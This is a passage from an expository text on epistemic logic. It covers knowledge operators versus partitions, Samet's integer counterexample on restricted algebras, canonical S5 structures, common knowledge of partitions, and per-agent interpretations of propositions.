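No other partition produces the same operator, because the formula for $P(s)$ recovers the cells of any partition from its operator.

### Infinitely many known events

An agent with a partition who knows each of infinitely many events also knows that they all hold, by the same argument as for two events:

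$$\bigcap_j \mathbf{K}(E_j) = \mathbf{K}\Big(\bigcap_j E_j\Big)$$

Aumann's conditions imply this equation, which is a little surprising because none of them involves infinitely many events. Halpern gives a direct proof. The intersection of the events $\mathbf{K}(E_j)$ is a fixed point by steps 1 and 2. It lies inside $\bigcap_j E_j$ by truth, so by step 3 it lies inside $\mathbf{K}(\bigcap_j E_j)$. The other inclusion follows from monotonicity.

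Without all three conditions, the equation may have to be assumed as a separate axiom. In *How Restrictive Are Information Partitions?*, Hammond (2005) calls this axiom "logical omniscience", using the term more narrowly than usual. He proves that an operator on all subsets comes from a possibility relation exactly when it satisfies this axiom and $\mathbf{K}(S) = S$. The states the agent considers possible at $s$ form the intersection of all the events the agent knows at $s$. By the axiom, the agent knows this intersection too, so the agent knows exactly those events that include it.

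Halpern proves the same correspondence and shows how further conditions restrict the relation. Truth and positive introspection again correspond to reflexivity and transitivity, while negative introspection makes the relation Euclidean, which means that if the agent considers $t$ and $u$ possible at $s$, then at $t$ the agent considers $u$ possible. Halpern calls this result set-theoretic completeness. Conditions on an operator suffice to guarantee a relation of the right kind, much as the axioms in an ordinary completeness theorem suffice to prove every valid formula. Aumann had already proved the result for partitions. Halpern also uses it to derive an ordinary completeness theorem for a fixed finite set of states, in the language with a symbol for every event.

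An agent whose possibility relation does not form a partition can sometimes learn more by reflecting on that relation. Hammond, following the economist John Geanakoplos, groups the states at which the agent considers the same states possible, and these groups always form a partition. At state $a$, where Fred has forgotten what Harriet told him, he considers both $a$ and $b$ possible, but the group is $\{a\}$.

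### Three operators that break the rule

Halpern shows that the equation for infinite intersections can fail if we drop any one of Aumann's conditions.

Let $S$ be the positive integers, and call an event cofinite if it contains all but finitely many of them. Let $\mathbf{K}(E) = E$ if $E$ is cofinite, and $\mathbf{K}(E) = \varnothing$ otherwise. This operator satisfies truth, monotonicity, positive introspection and the equation for finitely many events, but not negative introspection. At state 1 the agent knows $\neg\{2\}$, $\neg\{3\}$, $\neg\{4\}$ and so on, since these are all cofinite. The agent does not know their intersection, $\{1\}$, which is not cofinite, so the equation fails for this infinite family of events.

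No possibility relation produces this operator, because the agent at state 1 would have to consider only state 1 possible and would then know $\{1\}$, which it never does under this operator. Negative introspection also fails at state 1. The agent knows $\neg\{1\}$ at every state except 1, so the event that it does not know $\neg\{1\}$ is $\{1\}$, which it never knows.

If $\mathbf{K}(E)$ is instead $S$ for every cofinite event $E$ and $\varnothing$ for every other event, negative introspection holds but truth fails. At every state, the agent "knows" of each integer that it is not the actual state, but does not "know" the impossible event $\varnothing$. A person might hold beliefs like these about the winning ticket in an infinite lottery.

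Without monotonicity, even the finite version of the equation can fail, and three states are enough for a counterexample. Let $S = \{1,2,3\}$, let $\mathbf{K}(\{1\}) = \mathbf{K}(\{2,3\}) = \varnothing$, and let $\mathbf{K}(E) = E$ for the other six events. At state 1 the agent knows $\{1,2\}$ and $\{1,3\}$ but not their intersection, $\{1\}$.

### When only some sets count as events

Recovering the partition relied on treating every set of states as an event. The formula for $P(s)$ applies $\mathbf{K}$ to $\neg\{s\}$, and step 2 needs infinite unions. If every event must correspond to a sentence, these sets may not be events. The events then form an algebra $\mathcal{B}$, like the definable events of a structure, and an algebra may lack infinite intersections and single-state events.

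In *S5 knowledge without partitions*, Samet (2010) studies operators on such algebras. An algebra may leave out some subsets of $S$ because the language has only countably many sentences, or because the model assigns probabilities only to events in some σ-algebra. Samet requires $\mathbf{K}$ to map events in $\mathcal{B}$ to events in $\mathcal{B}$ and to satisfy truth, negative introspection and $\mathbf{K}(E \cap F) = \mathbf{K}(E) \cap \mathbf{K}(F)$. Given truth and negative introspection, the intersection condition is equivalent to monotonicity, so we can call these the S5 conditions.

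Partitions and S5 operators are equivalent approaches to knowledge when the operators are defined on all subsets of $S$. Samet shows that this equivalence fails for some smaller algebras $\mathcal{B}$, contrary to Geanakoplos's earlier statement that the two approaches are "completely equivalent". For some S5 operators, there is no partition of $S$ such that $s \in \mathbf{K}(E)$ exactly when $P(s) \subseteq E$ for every $E$ in $\mathcal{B}$, even if the cells of the partition don't have to be events in $\mathcal{B}$.

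Samet constructs an example by specifying the fixed points and defining $\mathbf{K}$ from them. He takes a smaller algebra inside $\mathcal{B}$ such that every event $E$ in $\mathcal{B}$ has a largest subset in the smaller algebra, and defines $\mathbf{K}(E)$ as that subset. Truth and monotonicity are immediate. Negative introspection holds because $\neg\mathbf{K}(E)$ is also in the smaller algebra, so it is its own largest subset there. By step 3, which still works in an algebra, every S5 operator arises in this way. Samet notes that Paul Halmos had proved these facts for abstract algebras in 1962. *Epistemic foundations for set-algebraic representations of knowledge* (Fukuda, 2019) examines more generally when a collection of events can summarize what an agent knows, and when that collection is a σ-algebra.

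### Remainders and positive numbers

In Samet's example the states are the integers. An arithmetic sequence is a set such as {..., −5, −2, 1, 4, 7, ...}, which continues in both directions with a constant non-zero step. The algebra generated by these sequences consists of $\varnothing$ and all finite unions of them. These are exactly the sets that repeat with some period, so we can call them periodic events. Examples are "the number is even" and "the number leaves remainder 1 or 2 when divided by 5".

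A non-empty periodic event always contains both positive and non-positive integers, so the set of positive integers, $N$, is not periodic. Samet adds $N$ to the algebra. The larger algebra $\mathcal{B}$ consists of the events

$$X = (E \cap N) \cup (F \cap \neg N)$$

where $E$ and $F$ are periodic. Among the positive integers, $X$ agrees with $E$, and among the others it agrees with $F$. The operator is

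$$\mathbf{K}(X) = E \cap F$$

This is the largest periodic event inside $X$. To check this, let $H$ be any periodic event inside $X$. The part of $H$ outside $E$ is periodic and contains no positive integers, so it is empty and $H \subseteq E$. Similarly, $H \subseteq F$. So $\mathbf{K}$ satisfies the S5 conditions, and its fixed points are the periodic events.

Let the letter $p$ mean "the number is positive", so that $V(p) = N$. To write $N$ in the form above, take $E = S$ and $F = \varnothing$. Then

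$$[\![Kp]\!] = \mathbf{K}(N) = S \cap \varnothing = \varnothing$$

and $Kp$ is true nowhere. Exchanging $E$ and $F$ shows that $K\neg p$ is true nowhere either. The agent never knows whether the number is positive.

But the agent knows every periodic event wherever it holds, and these events separate any two states. For example, at state 1 the agent knows that the remainder on division by 4 is 1, and at state 7 the agent knows that it is 3. Any two different integers leave different remainders when divided by a number larger than the difference between them.

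Suppose some partition produced $\mathbf{K}$. At state 1 the agent knows, for every $j$, the event $C_j$ that the number leaves the same remainder as 1 when divided by $j$. The cell $P(1)$ would have to lie inside every $C_j$, and 1 is the only integer in all of them. So $P(1)$ would be $\{1\}$, which lies inside $N$, and the agent would know $p$ at state 1. Since $Kp$ is true nowhere, no partition produces $\mathbf{K}$. The same argument rules out every other possibility relation.

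We can picture an agent who can find out any remainder but can draw conclusions from only finitely many at a time. All the remainders together identify the number, but any finite number of them leaves infinitely many positive and infinitely many negative candidates.

The equation for infinite intersections fails here even when the intersection is an event. Let $X_j$ be the event that the number is positive or belongs to $C_j$. By the formula for $\mathbf{K}$, $\mathbf{K}(X_j) = C_j$, so at state 1 the agent knows every $X_j$ but not their intersection $N$, which is in $\mathcal{B}$. Halpern's proof fails here because it requires the intersection of the events $\mathbf{K}(X_j)$ to be an event, and that intersection is $\{1\}$, which is not in $\mathcal{B}$.

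Samet has a similar example with uncountably many states. Each state is an infinite sequence of zeros and ones, which we can read as coin tosses with 1 for heads. The agent knows the result of each toss, but does not know at any state whether heads comes up only finitely often.

### When a partition exists

Samet calls the set of fixed points that contain $s$ the *ken* at $s$. Let $\Pi(s)$ be the intersection of all the events in it. States with the same ken have the same $\Pi(s)$, and these sets partition $S$. An S5 operator on an algebra comes from a partition if and only if the following holds for every state $s$ and every event $E$ in the algebra:

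> If $\Pi(s) \subseteq E$, then some event in the ken at $s$ is already a subset of $E$.

In other words, whatever follows from everything the agent knows at $s$ also follows from a single thing the agent knows. (Samet states the condition in terms of the complement of $E$.)

If the condition holds, the sets $\Pi(s)$ are the cells of a partition that produces $\mathbf{K}$. When $\Pi(s) \subseteq E$, the ken at $s$ contains an event $F \subseteq E$, so $s \in F = \mathbf{K}(F) \subseteq \mathbf{K}(E)$. When $s \in \mathbf{K}(E)$, the ken at $s$ contains $\mathbf{K}(E)$, so $\Pi(s) \subseteq \mathbf{K}(E) \subseteq E$.

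Conversely, suppose that a partition with cells $P(s)$ produces $\mathbf{K}$. The agent knows every event in the ken at $s$, so each of these events includes $P(s)$, and therefore $P(s) \subseteq \Pi(s)$. If $\Pi(s) \subseteq E$, then $P(s) \subseteq E$, so $s \in \mathbf{K}(E)$, and $\mathbf{K}(E)$ is the single event we need.

The condition fails for the integers, since $\Pi(1) = \{1\}$ lies inside $N$ but no periodic event containing 1 does.

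Some partition always produces $\mathbf{K}$ if the algebra is finite, even if $S$ is infinite. The ken at $s$ is then finite, and the intersection of finitely many fixed points is a fixed point, so $\Pi(s)$ is in the ken. This covers every model with finitely many states. A partition also produces $\mathbf{K}$ whenever the algebra contains all the sets $\Pi(s)$. But a partition can produce $\mathbf{K}$ even when those sets are not events. If we remove $N$ from Samet's example and keep only the periodic events, $\mathbf{K}$ leaves every event unchanged. The partition into single integers produces this operator, although no single integer is an event.

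In a small algebra, several partitions may produce the same operator. If the only events are $\varnothing$ and $S$, the agent knows $S$ at every state and $\varnothing$ at none, whatever the partition. The sets $\Pi(s)$ form the coarsest of the partitions that produce the operator. Samet also shows that an S5 operator on an algebra extends to an S5 operator on all subsets of $S$ exactly when a partition produces it.

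Kripke structures avoid this difficulty because their operators come from partitions by definition, even if we look only at definable events. The difficulty arises when we start with an operator and assume that some partition must produce it.

### Why no axioms can exclude the other operators

Samet proves that no axiom added to S5 can hold for all the operators that come from partitions and fail for the rest. Such an axiom would be valid in every partition model. Since S5 is complete for those models, the axiom would already be a theorem of S5, so it would be valid under every S5 operator, including the one on the integers.

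We can see why in the integer example by building a partition model that satisfies the same formulas. Each integer $n$ becomes two states, $n^+$ and $n^-$, which together form a cell. Each event $(E \cap N) \cup (F \cap \neg N)$ becomes the set that contains $n^+$ for every $n$ in $E$ and $n^-$ for every $n$ in $F$. The agent knows the translated event at $n^+$ and $n^-$ exactly when $n$ is in both $E$ and $F$, which matches $\mathbf{K}$. The letter $p$ is true at every $n^+$ and false at every $n^-$. A positive integer $n$ satisfies the same formulas in Samet's structure as $n^+$ does here, and any other integer $n$ satisfies the same formulas as $n^-$.

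In this model, the agent does not know $p$ at $1^+$ because $1^-$ is in the same cell. $1^-$ leaves the same remainders as 1 but isn't positive. No integer has both properties, so Samet's structure has no state to represent the agent's uncertainty. The two structures have the same algebra and operator and differ only in their states. Samet uses a theorem of Bjarni Jónsson and Alfred Tarski to show that every S5 operator on an algebra of events has a counterpart of this kind that comes from a partition.

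Infinite intersections are not a problem within the algebra either. Their counterpart there is the greatest lower bound, the largest event in the algebra that lies inside all the given events. *Complete Additivity and Modal Incompleteness* (Holliday and Litak, 2018) stresses that this bound can differ from the intersection. The intersection of the events $C_j$ is $\{1\}$, but their greatest lower bound in $\mathcal{B}$ is $\varnothing$, which equals $\mathbf{K}(N)$. So the operator preserves greatest lower bounds but not intersections. Another theorem of Jónsson and Tarski, restated in *Closure algebras of depth two with extremal relations* (Düntsch and Dzik, 2023), implies that every S5 operator preserves all the greatest lower bounds that exist in its algebra.

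With several agents, models that do come from partitions can also differ because of infinite intersections. According to *Infinitary S5-epistemic logic*, a set of formulas may have many different models because each model determines what the agents know about infinite intersections of events, while a formula can combine only finitely many conditions. Allowing infinite conjunctions up to some fixed size does not remove this mismatch.

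## States defined as lists of formulas, and what agents know of the model

We use agent 2's partition to determine whether agent 1 knows that agent 2 knows an event, which raises the question of whether agent 1 must also know that partition. *Interactive and common knowledge of information partitions* (Moscati, 2007) illustrates the problem with a number from 1 to 6. Ann's cells are {1,2}, {3,4,5} and {6}, and Bob's are {1}, {2,3}, {4,5} and {6}. Bob knows that the number is at most 4 at states 1, 2 and 3. If the number is 1, Ann's cell {1,2} lies inside {1,2,3}, so in the model she knows that Bob knows this. But a real Ann could hardly reach this conclusion without knowing how Bob gets his information. If she thought he might confuse 2 with 5, she couldn't rule out that he doesn't know. Yet no formula expresses "Ann knows Bob's partition", because a partition is neither a formula nor an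 event.

Moscati answers that Ann needs no further knowledge. The operator $\mathbf{K}$ applies to sets, and the event that Bob knows the number is at most 4 is the set {1,2,3}, which is also the event that the number is at most 3. At state 1 Ann knows this event, however we describe it. This is correct, and it shows that the calculation needs no extra premise, but it doesn't establish when the model describes Ann well. As Moscati accepts, a real person could know that the number is at most 3 and have no idea what Bob knows.

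Aumann argued in 1976 that we can assume common knowledge of the partitions without loss of generality. A full description of a state includes how each person gets information, so uncertainty about someone's partition is uncertainty about the state. When two of the muddy children were unsure whether the third could see, we modeled their uncertainty this way, by making two versions of each state. But the larger model has its own partitions, and we can ask whether those are common knowledge too. Aumann later tried to stop this regress by constructing the states and partitions from formulas.

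### The canonical structure

A set of formulas is *consistent* if no contradiction follows from it in S5. A formula follows from a set if we can derive it from the set's members and the theorems of S5 by propositional reasoning. We may apply generalization, the step from $\varphi$ to $K_i\varphi$, to theorems but not to the members of the set, because assuming that $p$ is true does not let us conclude that agent 1 knows it.

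A consistent set is *maximal* if it contains either $\varphi$ or $\neg\varphi$ for every formula $\varphi$. For example, the formulas true at any given state of a Kripke structure form a maximal consistent set. The *canonical structure* uses these sets as its states:

- $S$ is the set of all maximal consistent sets of formulas.
- $V(p)$ is the set of all states that contain $p$.
- Two states are in the same cell of agent $i$ if they contain the same formulas beginning with $K_i$.

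There are now two ways for a formula to hold at a state $s$. It can belong to $s$, or it can be true at $s$ according to the truth clauses, which may depend on other states. The *truth lemma* is that these always agree:

$$(M,s) \models \varphi \iff \varphi \in s$$

The proof is by induction on the structure of formulas. For letters, the lemma follows from the definition of $V$. The cases for "not" and "and" hold because a maximal consistent set contains exactly one of $\varphi$ and $\neg\varphi$, and contains $\varphi \wedge \psi$ exactly when it contains both $\varphi$ and $\psi$.

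For knowledge, suppose first that $K_i\varphi \in s$. Then every $t$ in $P_i(s)$ also contains $K_i\varphi$. Since $K_i\varphi \Rightarrow \varphi$ is a theorem, every such $t$ contains $\varphi$ too. By the induction hypothesis, $\varphi$ is true at every such $t$, so $K_i\varphi$ is true at $s$.

Now suppose that $K_i\varphi \notin s$. We need a state in $P_i(s)$ where $\varphi$ is false. Let $\Delta$ be the set of all formulas in $s$ of the form $K_i\psi$ or $\neg K_i\psi$. If $\Delta \cup \{\neg\varphi\}$ were inconsistent, then $\chi \Rightarrow \varphi$ would be a theorem for some finite conjunction $\chi$ of members of $\Delta$. By generalization and distribution, $K_i\chi \Rightarrow K_i\varphi$ would be a theorem too. But agent $i$ knows each member of $\Delta$ by positive or negative introspection, so $K_i\chi \in s$. Then $K_i\varphi$ would also be in $s$, contradicting our assumption.

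So $\Delta$ together with $\neg\varphi$ is consistent. We can extend this set to a maximal consistent set $t$ by going through all the formulas and adding each one or its negation. Since $t$ contains the same $K_i$ formulas as $s$, $t$ is in $P_i(s)$. It also contains $\neg\varphi$, so $\varphi$ is false at $t$, and $K_i\varphi$ is false at $s$.

The lemma shows that S5 is complete. If $\varphi$ is not a theorem, then $\neg\varphi$ is consistent and belongs to some state, where $\varphi$ is false. So every valid formula is a theorem.

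Van Ditmarsch and colleagues point out that the lemma fails if we add an operator for common knowledge. Any finite number of formulas from the set $\{\neg C_Gp, E_Gp, E_G^2p, E_G^3p, \ldots\}$ can be true together, and a derivation uses only finitely many assumptions, so the set is consistent. Some maximal consistent set therefore contains all of these formulas, but they cannot all be true at any state of any structure. To prove completeness for the larger language, logicians instead use maximal consistent sets of the subformulas of a single formula.

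### From four states to a continuum

With one agent and one letter, the canonical structure has just four states:

| State | Formulas that identify it | The agent's cell |
|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ | $Kp$ | $\{w_1\}$ |
| $w_2$ | $p$ and $\neg Kp$ | $\{w_2, w_3\}$ |
| $w_3$ | $\neg p$ and $\neg K\neg p$ | $\{w_2, w_3\}$ |
| $w_4$ | $K\neg p$ | $\{w_4\}$ |

There are no others because, with one agent, two states satisfy the same formulas if they have the same label and the same labels occur in their cells. Pairing all such states gives a bisimulation. With one letter, $p$ is true throughout the cell, false throughout it, or true at some states and false at others. The first two possibilities give one state each, and the third gives two.

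The same reasoning gives the number of states for $n$ letters. There are $N = 2^n$ possible labels, and a state consists of a set of labels and one member of that set, which is the state's own label. This gives $N \cdot 2^{N-1}$ states, which is 32 for two letters and 1,024 for three.

With two agents, even one primitive proposition gives infinitely many states. Heifetz's *How canonical is the canonical model?* shows this with a structure whose states each consist of a truth value for $p$ and an infinite sequence of zeros and ones for each agent. Heifetz excludes some sequences, but we can allow them all here. Ann and Bob each know their own sequence. Ann's first digit is 1 if she knows whether $p$ is true and 0 if she doesn't. Her second digit is 1 if she knows Bob's first digit, her third is 1 if she knows Bob's second, and so on. Bob's digits work the same way. Ann cannot tell two states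 apart if her sequence is the same in both and the states agree on every value her 1s indicate she knows.

Each digit corresponds to a formula. Ann's second digit is 1 exactly when she knows whether Bob knows whether $p$, and her third is 1 exactly when she knows whether Bob knows whether she knows whether $p$. States with different digits therefore satisfy different formulas. There are as many infinite sequences of zeros and ones as there are real numbers, so the canonical structure has at least continuum many states. If there are countably many formulas, there are only continuum many sets of formulas, so the structure has exactly continuum many states.

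The difference comes from introspection. With one agent, $KKp$ is equivalent to $Kp$, and $K\neg Kp$ is equivalent to $\neg Kp$, so nesting operators adds nothing. With more agents, Bob can know $p$ whether or not Ann knows that he does, and Ann can know that he does whether or not Bob knows that she does. Sergei Artemov found the four states for one agent, but his later paper *Towards Syntactic Epistemic Logic* mistakenly gives the size as a continuum for any number of agents.

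### Other partitions on the same states

In the canonical structure, the formulas in each state determine the partitions. Aumann argues that to "know" agent $i$'s operator, someone need only know that it turns a formula $f$ into the formula "agent $i$ knows $f$". Anyone who understands the language knows this. Aumann concludes that everyone also "knows" the partitions, with quotation marks because the operators express a different kind of knowledge.

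Moscati objects that such knowledge would be of little use in a game. A player can understand what it means for a rival to know that it will snow without being able to tell whether the rival knows it. But Aumann uses "know" in this special sense only for operators and partitions, so the formula $K_jK_if$ still has its ordinary meaning, that $j$ knows that $i$ knows $f$.

Heifetz raises a more serious objection. Understanding the operators may well be part of understanding the language, but it doesn't follow that everyone knows the partitions, because many partitions fit the same formulas. Aumann's are the coarsest of these. We can't merge any of their cells, since states in the same cell must contain the same $K_i$ formulas, but we can sometimes split one.

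Splitting a cell of agent $i$ cannot make a true $K_i\varphi$ false, because $\varphi$ then has to be true at fewer states. But it can make a false $K_i\varphi$ true, if one of the pieces contains no state where $\varphi$ is false. To prevent this, every formula that is true somewhere in the original cell must be true somewhere in each piece. Simon (1999), in *The difference between common knowledge of formulas and sets*, calls such pieces dense in the cell. We can't split $\{w_2, w_3\}$ this way, because $p$ is true only at $w_2$. No finite cell can be split this way, but some infinite cells can.

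If all of Ann's digits are 0, she knows neither whether $p$ is true nor any of Bob's digits, so her cell includes every sequence Bob could have. We can split this cell by whether Bob's sequence contains finitely or infinitely many 1s. A formula with at most $n$ nested operators depends only on $p$ and the first $n$ digits of each sequence. Whatever Bob's first $n$ digits are, the rest can contain finitely or infinitely many 1s, so a formula that is true somewhere in the cell is true somewhere in both pieces. After the split, Ann knows whether Bob's sequence has finitely many 1s, which she didn't know before, but every formula keeps its truth value at every state.

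We can split any of Ann's cells in this structure in a similar way if her sequence there has infinitely many 0s, and likewise for Bob's. There is a continuum of such cells, and we can decide separately whether to split each one. Heifetz concludes that with two agents and one letter, there are as many suitable pairs of partitions as there are sets of real numbers. Simon gets the same number by splitting one cell in different ways.

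So even a complete list of the true formulas doesn't determine which partition Ann has. Heifetz therefore calls common knowledge of the partitions a meaningful "meta-assumption". Choosing the coarsest partitions is still an assumption about the agents, and they would have to share it, though it could be defended as the natural choice because these partitions give the agents no information beyond what the formulas require.

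The problem does not arise in the same way for probabilities. If the agents' probabilities are countably additive, the probabilities of events that involve finitely many levels determine the probabilities of infinite combinations of these events, such as "Bob's sequence has finitely many 1s". Heifetz notes that in 1985 Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir constructed a universal model of this kind, in which each state uniquely determines the agents' beliefs.

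### Expressing common knowledge of the model inside it

Some game theorists have tried to replace the informal assumption with a formal one. Fukuda's *Are the Players in an Interactive Belief Model Meta-certain of the Model* (2021) proposes a test that uses only events. Players pass if, whenever one of them believes an event, it is common belief that this player believes it.

This is a very demanding test for knowledge based on partitions. At $s$, agent $i$ knows the event $P_i(s)$, which it knows only at the states in that cell. If it is common knowledge at $s$ that agent $i$ knows this event, the cell of the meet that contains $s$ must lie inside $P_i(s)$, so the two cells are equal. The same holds for every agent and state, so all the agents must have the same partition and nobody has private information. The three-state model fails, for example, because at $u$ agent 1 knows that it is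 sunny but this is not common knowledge. Fukuda's test therefore seems to require common knowledge of what each agent actually knows, while the original puzzle was about the weaker condition of common knowledge of what each agent *would* know at each state.

Game theorists do not always need the players to pass this test. Fukuda considers the standard argument that players who commonly believe in one another's rationality will avoid strictly dominated actions, which are worse than some alternative whatever the others do. By the same argument, they will also avoid actions that become dominated once those are removed, and so on. The argument works if the players reason logically and each is certain of their own strategy and of how their own beliefs arise.

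*Strategically Analogous Mechanisms* (2026) relaxes the assumption instead. It replaces partitions with a set for each agent, which represents the payoff comparisons that agent is aware of. Other agents need not know which set this is. This allows more uncertainty about other agents, but the family of possible sets must still be common knowledge.

### Common knowledge of formulas and of events

Suppose we keep Aumann's partitions. By definition, the formulas an agent knows at a state determine the agent's cell. Simon shows that the formulas that are common knowledge at a state often don't determine the cell of the meet, even though that cell is the smallest event that is common knowledge there. All the states in one cell of the meet have the same commonly known formulas, but states in different cells can have the same ones too.

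Simon proves that if there are countably many formulas, the set of formulas that are common knowledge at a state is shared by all the states of either exactly one cell of the meet or uncountably many. The muddy children before the father's announcement are an example of the first case. Suppose it is common knowledge that each of three children can see whether the others are muddy, and that no child knows whether their own forehead is muddy. *Towards Syntactic Epistemic Logic* proves that these assumptions, together with the facts about who is muddy, determine whether each formula is true. So exactly eight states of the canonical structure contain the assumptions, one for each combination of muddy and clean foreheads, and they form one cell of the meet.

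At the other extreme, it may be that nothing is common knowledge except the theorems of S5. With at least two agents, uncountably many cells of the meet fit this description. To construct one, take a finite structure for each satisfiable formula in which the formula is true at some state. Then join all these structures into a single chain, making the links far enough from those states that each formula remains true. Every satisfiable formula is now true somewhere in one connected structure, so only theorems are common knowledge. Each agent's cells in this structure are finite. With finitely many letters and agents, there are also cells of the meet where only theorems are common knowledge but some of the agents' own cells are infinite. So there is more than one cell of the meet, and by Simon's first result there must be uncountably many. (Simon's own proof also covers countably many letters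 and agents.)

Simon finds this close to a paradox. We would like to tell the agents which cell of the meet they are in before they receive any private information, just as we explain the rules of a card game before dealing. Listing the commonly known formulas may not be enough to identify the cell. We could choose one state from each cell and announce it as the cell's label, but that would be like explaining the rules by describing a possible deal. Simon remarks that some people may consider it a kind of cheating.

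### A description with many structures

Each state of the canonical structure determines whether each formula is true, but ordinary descriptions rarely do. Suppose we are told only that it is sunny, that agent 2 knows this and that agent 1 does not. The three-state model fits this description at $s$, but there agent 1 also knows that agent 2 knows whether it is sunny, which was not part of the description.

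Another structure fits the description equally well. It has states $s$, $x$ and $y$, and it is sunny at $s$ and $x$ only. Agent 1 cannot tell any of the three apart, and agent 2's cells are $\{s\}$ and $\{x,y\}$. At $s$, agent 2 knows that it is sunny but agent 1 does not. Agent 1 also considers $x$ possible, and at $x$ agent 2 doesn't know whether it is sunny. So in this structure, agent 1 does not know at $s$ that agent 2 knows whether it is sunny.

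Artemov calls the problem with choosing just one of these structures *overspecification*. Adding to a description doesn't always solve it. If $p$ is the only letter and the description is that two agents both know $p$, we still can't tell whether agent 2 knows that agent 1 knows it. But if the description is that $p$ is common knowledge, then for every formula, either it or its negation follows. Whenever $\varphi$ follows from this description, so does $K_i\varphi$, and whenever $\neg\varphi$ follows, so does $\neg K_i\varphi$.

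Artemov proves that a consistent description has an exact model if and only if it settles every formula, meaning that either the formula or its negation follows from it. An exact model is a state of some structure at which the true formulas are just those that follow from the description. A description with an exact model settles every formula because every formula is either true or false at a state. Conversely, if a consistent description settles every formula, the formulas that follow from it form a maximal consistent set. This set is a state of the canonical structure, and by the truth lemma it is an exact model.

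*Knowing the Model* (Artemov, 2016) shows that if we represent an incomplete description by the set of all canonical states that contain it, the result is often not a Kripke structure. With one agent, the description $p$ gives $w_1$ and $w_2$. If we delete the other states, $w_2$ is alone in its cell. The truth clause then makes $Kp$ true there, although $w_2$ contains $\neg Kp$. To make $Kp$ false again, we would have to restore $w_3$, where the description is false. Of the fifteen non-empty sets of these four states, only seven are Kripke structures, namely those that contain both $w_2$ and $w_3$ or neither.

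The set of all states that contain a description is a Kripke structure exactly when the description implies that it is common knowledge. For example, "$p$ is common knowledge" implies this, but "$p$" alone doesn't. Artemov sees this condition as a formal version of the assumption that the agents have common knowledge of the model, which would include interpreting its primitive propositions the same way.

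Artemov proposes defining the situation by a set of formulas and considering all the structures that fit it. We accept a conclusion only if it is true wherever all the formulas in the set are true. By completeness, these are exactly the conclusions we can derive from the set in S5.

In a variant of the muddy children puzzle, the father announces that exactly $k$ children are muddy. The story doesn't specify whether any child already knew about their own forehead, so no single structure matches it, but we can still work out what the children know after the announcement. A child who sees $k$ muddy foreheads must be clean, and a child who sees $k-1$ must be muddy. Everyone can follow this reasoning, so it becomes common knowledge that all the children know whether they are muddy.

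### Reasons to keep a single structure

The original muddy children puzzle has an exact model, the cube of eight states. Artemov considers this a lucky exception and argues that most descriptions leave something open. That is plausible for descriptions in everyday language, but it is an impression rather than a theorem. Puzzles and games often come with rules that everyone is supposed to know, and a single structure may then be exactly what the puzzle's author intended. According to Artemov, a natural description of a poker deal also settles every formula.

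People who use a structure that is too specific often still get the right answer. Artemov suggests that this is because they avoid relying on features that the description does not support. Similarly, a careful geometry student who draws a triangle doesn't use its particular angles in a proof about all triangles.

One structure is also enough to show that a conclusion does *not* follow from a description. The structure with $s$, $x$ and $y$ shows that our description of the weather doesn't imply that agent 1 knows that agent 2 knows whether it is sunny. If the structure is small, the labelling algorithm can quickly find the truth value of any formula in it. Showing that a conclusion does follow requires either a derivation or a check of many structures.

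This advantage disappears when the structure is very large. For $n$ muddy children, the cube has $2^n$ states, while the length of the description grows only as $n^2$. According to Artemov, there are more than $10^{24}$ ways to deal poker hands to four players. Players can't go through that many states, so they reason from the rules.

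## Propositions that agents interpret differently or that lack a truth value

An ordinary Kripke structure has one interpretation, which applies to every agent and gives each primitive proposition a truth value at every state. Everyday language often violates both assumptions. Two people can disagree about which cars count as red, and an investor who has never heard of price-earnings ratios has no view on whether a company's ratio is high. We can relax the two assumptions one at a time.

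### One interpretation for each agent

Halpern points out that what one agent calls "red" may not be "red" to another, and suggests giving each agent a separate interpretation. Halpern and Kets work out the details in *A logic for reasoning about ambiguity* (2018). They assign each primitive proposition $p$ an event $V_i(p)$ for each agent $i$, and leave the states and partitions unchanged.

The truth of a formula therefore depends on an agent as well as a state. Write $(M,s,i) \models \varphi$ for "$\varphi$ is true at $s$ according to agent $i$". Three of the clauses hardly change:

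- $(M,s,i) \models p$ if and only if $s \in V_i(p)$.
- $(M,s,i) \models \neg\varphi$ if and only if it is not the case that $(M,s,i) \models \varphi$.
- $(M,s,i) \models \varphi \wedge \psi$ if and only if $(M,s,i) \models \varphi$ and $(M,s,i) \models \psi$.

"According to agent $i$" refers only to what $i$ means by the words. Agent $i$ may not know that $\varphi$ is true, because $i$ may not know which state is the actual one.

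The clause for knowledge requires a decision. When agent 1 says "agent 2 knows that the car is red", does "red" have agent 1's meaning or agent 2's? Halpern and Kets consider both answers:

- *Outermost scope.* $(M,s,i) \models K_j\varphi$ if and only if $(M,t,i) \models \varphi$ for every $t$ in $P_j(s)$. The speaker's reading applies throughout, which suits speakers who have never considered that others might use the word differently.
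- *Innermost scope.* $(M,s,i) \models K_j\varphi$ if and only if $(M,t,j) \models \varphi$ for every $t$ in $P_j(s)$. The knower's reading applies, which suits speakers who realize that meanings vary.

(Halpern and Kets state these rules for probabilities and define belief as probability 1. The versions above use the agent's whole cell instead.)

A structure has two states, $a$ and $b$, and $p$ means "the car is red". Agent 1 calls the car red in both states, and agent 2 only at $a$, so $V_1(p) = \{a,b\}$ and $V_2(p) = \{a\}$. If each agent's only information is whether the car is red in that agent's own sense, then agent 1 has the single cell $\{a,b\}$, and agent 2 has the cells $\{a\}$ and $\{b\}$. The table shows where four formulas are true.

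| Formula | Outermost, according to agent 1 | Outermost, according to agent 2 | Innermost, according to either |
|---|---|---|---|
| $K_1p$ | a and b | nowhere | a and b |
| $K_2p$ | a and b | a | a |
| $K_1K_2p$ | a and b | nowhere | nowhere |
| $K_2K_1p$ | a and b | nowhere | a and b |

Under innermost scope, the truth of $K_jp$ does not depend on who is speaking, because $p$ inside $K_j$ always has agent $j$'s meaning. But knowledge no longer implies truth. At $b$, according to agent 2, $K_1p$ is true and $p$ is false. That is, agent 1 knows that the car is red, and it isn't red. Agent 1 is not mistaken about the car, because the first "red" has agent 1's meaning and the second has agent 2's.

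Truth values and events still match after this change, except that each formula now has an event $[\![\varphi]\!]_i$ for each agent. The rules for "not" and "and" apply to each agent's events separately. The rule for knowledge is

$$[\![K_j\varphi]\!]_i = \mathbf{K}_j([\![\varphi]\!]_i) \ \text{(outermost)}, \qquad [\![K_j\varphi]\!]_i = \mathbf{K}_j([\![\varphi]\!]_j) \ \text{(innermost)}$$

The earlier proof by induction still works. Under innermost scope, the induction hypothesis has to cover all the agents at once, since agent 1's event for $K_2p$ depends on agent 2's event for $p$.

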